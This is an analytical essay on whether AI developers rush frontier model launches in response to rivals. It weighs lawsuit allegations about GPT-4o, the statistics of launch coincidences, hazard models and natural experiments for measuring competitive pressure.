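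These are allegations, and they have less independent support than the number of lawsuits suggests. Two complaints from Tech Justice Law, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), describe the launch in nearly the same words. Both take the employee's remark about the prematurely planned launch party from the Washington Post's 2024 report, so all three documents rely on the same anonymous source for it. State lawsuits can overlap too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints that eight states announced on 14 October, all with the same counsel.

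The courts may never decide why OpenAI chose to release GPT-4o on 13 May. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. A jury could find that GPT-4o was defective, or that OpenAI tested it too little, without deciding whether Google influenced the release date. Motive matters more for punitive damages, which the Carrier family is seeking and which California allows for malice, oppression or fraud.

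OpenAI's defence has also focused on other matters. In November 2025 it told the court that the teenager had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that this ignored the evidence of a rushed launch, as Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports. OpenAI did not concede that claim by leaving it unanswered in public. A launch calendar from before Altman heard about Google's event, along with its testing schedule, would settle the point.

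### How often launches coincide by chance

Commentators often infer a motive from the timing of two releases. Cuofano (2026), for example, writes in *The Map of AI* that OpenAI "fired back" with GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. To judge that claim, it helps to know how often two launches would fall within a week of each other if developers ignored each other.

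The simplest assumption is that launches happen at random at a steady rate, λ (lambda) per day. Then:

λ = ln 2 / median gap between launches

chance of at least one launch in seven days = 1 − exp(−7 × λ)

If the median gap were 11 days, λ would be 0.063 and the chance would be 36%. The real gap seems to be shorter. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot between March 2023 and July 2026, with a median gap of seven days in the first half of 2026. That gap makes λ 0.099 and the chance 50%, so two launches in one week are very weak evidence that one caused the other.

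The count includes each developer's own launches, and OpenAI can't be reacting to a rival when it follows its own launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, after seven days. In Segreto's data, OpenAI launched about once every 35 days in 2026. Excluding OpenAI's own launches lowers the chance that some rival launches within a week of OpenAI from 50% to about 39%.

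Cuofano's example is narrower because it specifies both companies and which one released first. OpenAI was launching something every 35 days on average, so it had an 18% chance of a release in the week after Opus 4.7 even if it wasn't reacting. A release that week is therefore only weak evidence of a reaction. If Anthropic launched six models, OpenAI would follow within a week at least three times by chance about 8% of the time. Four out of six would be more convincing, at about 1%, provided the researcher had picked this pair of companies before looking at the dates. Seven developers form 42 ordered pairs, and at least one pair will usually look suspicious by chance.

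For the same reason, clusters of launches look more impressive than they are. In July 2026, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 all came out within eight days (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). At Segreto's median rate, any given launch has about a 5% chance of being followed by at least three more within eight days. Segreto counted 23 launches in about half a year, so chance alone would produce about one such cluster in that time.

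Launches in early 2026 came eight days apart on average, with a median gap of seven days. If their timing had been random, the median would have been 5.5 days. If developers had regularly responded to each other's launches within days, it would have been lower still, because there would have been many short gaps and a few long ones. The launches were therefore spread slightly more evenly than chance predicts, which is weak evidence against bunching. With only 23 launches, though, the difference could easily be noise.

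All these figures assume a steady rate, which is clearly wrong over longer periods. The average gap was 38 days in 2023. Segreto attributes much of the fall since then to more companies entering the market, although OpenAI and Anthropic also roughly halved their own gaps from year to year. Launches can also cluster for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as a conference or a new generation of chips.

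The results also depend on what counts as a launch. Artificial Analysis lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as one of four launches in July, yet Segreto says Meta has shipped no frontier language model since April 2025. Open-weight models can have more than one launch date. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on the day it announced the model but published the parameters 11 days later. The paper recommends recording four milestones for every model: the announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the parameters, and when a particular group can run it. Recording a fifth date, when the developer had planned to launch the model, would help more than the other four to distinguish a reaction from a coincidence.

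### Estimating the effect of a rival's launch

A hazard model is a better tool than counting coincidences. Medical researchers use it to find out what raises a patient's risk of dying on a given day. Here the event is a release, and the model estimates how a rival's launch changes its daily chance:

daily chance of release = baseline × exp(b × rival + c × readiness + d × calendar)

The variable "rival" is 1 if a competitor has launched in the past week and 0 otherwise. Readiness could be the share of tests the developer has finished, and the calendar term accounts for holidays and conferences. The main result is the hazard ratio, exp(b), which is the factor by which a rival's launch multiplies the daily chance of release. A ratio of 1 means that the launch makes no difference. For a developer that launches every 35 days on average, a ratio of 2 would raise the chance of a release in the following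 week from 18% to 33%.

There are too few public launch dates for this to work well. If a rival has launched recently on about half of all days, a standard sample-size formula implies that it takes about 65 launches to reliably detect a doubling of the launch rate, and about 630 to detect a 25% increase. Segreto's 67 launches barely meet the first requirement, and they come from seven developers over a period in which the pace of launches changed several-fold.

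Data on more launches wouldn't fix the other problems. Outsiders can't see when a project is ready, so in the model, two projects that finish together could look like one developer chasing another. The model would also miss reactions that come before a rival's launch. If the allegations about GPT-4o are right, OpenAI reacted to Google's launch the day before it happened. The "rival" variable would therefore have to include launches that a developer expects, so researchers would need to know what its executives had heard.

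Records of planned launch dates would make it much easier to show that a reaction caused a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators, and an evaluator could record each week the planned launch date, the safety tests still to do, and the reason for any change since the previous week. Suppose the planned date normally slips by two days a week but moves five days earlier in weeks when a rival launches. The effect of a rival's launch is then seven days. If the weekly changes have a standard deviation of 10 days, data from 25 rival launches would be enough to estimate that effect to within about four days either way.

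The list of unfinished tests matters as much as the launch date, because the date alone doesn't show whether a developer cut its safety work. A developer that launches a week early may have dropped two tests, or it may have completed every test and given up only spare time in its schedule.

A developer might well refuse, since it especially wants to keep its launch plans from competitors, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sealing the log until some months after each launch would reduce the risk of a competitor seeing those plans. None of the four projects OpenAI agreed to in November is about launch planning. The log would also record only reactions to surprises, because a developer that expects a rival's model in May may account for it in its first plan. Staff who know that an evaluator is recording their dates could also keep the plans vague.

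### Studies that come close

Nobody appears to have published a hazard model of frontier releases. Economic models of AI races don't substitute for one. Gan, for example, assumes the strength of competition instead of estimating it from launch dates.

The best precedent comes from structural biology, where teams compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures with objective quality scores. They found that the most promising proteins attracted more competitors and that teams finished those structures faster and at lower quality. According to Clancy's summary, researchers also spent less time working with their data when more rivals were studying the same protein. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This comparison makes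 it persuasive that competition lowered quality, because if promising proteins were simply harder to model well, those scientists should have had the same trouble.

The biologists had a strong incentive to hurry. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams beaten to a structure received 21% fewer citations.

An AI version would also need a record of when work on each model began and ended, a quality measure that the developer doesn't control, and a comparison group with less reason to race. Developers don't publish those dates, though they do publish some such quality measures, and it's hard to think of a frontier developer that would belong in the comparison group.

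*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) applies Hill and Stein's approach to AI, but to models that other people build from a developer's base model. It covers 66,935 such models on Hugging Face, built from 805 popular base models. It estimates that releasing a model 30 days later after its base model is associated with about 3% fewer "likes" from users, and that doubling the number of competing models released in the same week is associated with about 5% fewer.

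These penalties are small, and the one for lateness may not be real. Liu and colleagues collected every model's likes on a single day in February 2026, so models released later had less time to collect them. Because they compare models whose base models appeared in the same month, a longer wait before release almost always means less time on the site. They adjust for downloads, which also build up over time, but that probably removes only part of the problem. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, likes measure popularity, and they are weak evidence of quality or safety.

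The study also doesn't show whether anyone released a model sooner because a rival had, since it tests only whether the community rewards early release. Those adapting models on Hugging Face range from companies to hobbyists, and few of them face safety decisions like a frontier developer's.

### Surprises and government delays

Researchers could use a natural experiment without knowing developers' planned launch dates. If an event outside developers' control changed the date of one company's launch, researchers could check whether its rivals' launch dates moved too. The event must be a surprise, or the rivals will have adjusted to it already, and it must affect their decisions only by changing the first company's launch date.

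R1 meets the first condition fairly well, because few people expected a cheap Chinese model to perform so strongly. It fails the second because other developers also learned cheaper training methods from it, so a faster launch afterwards could reflect better methods as much as fear of losing customers.

The shutdown of June 2026 was almost the reverse. The Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market on a date that no developer had chosen. If competition makes rivals hurry, they should have hurried less for a while. But the order also showed them that officials could take a model off the market. A developer that postponed a launch that month might have done so because it faced less competition or because it feared government action, and a researcher couldn't tell which from launch dates alone.

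Routine government reviews might provide a better natural experiment. According to a summary by jdinkla (2026), Axios reported in May 2026 on a draft US executive order that would let developers share models with the government up to 90 days before release. A voluntary scheme makes a poor experiment, because a developer in a hurry can share its model late or not at all. If reviews were compulsory and their length depended on how busy the reviewers were, some launches would be delayed by weeks for reasons unrelated to the model or the market. Researchers could then see whether rivals used the extra weeks to finish their tests or to launch first.
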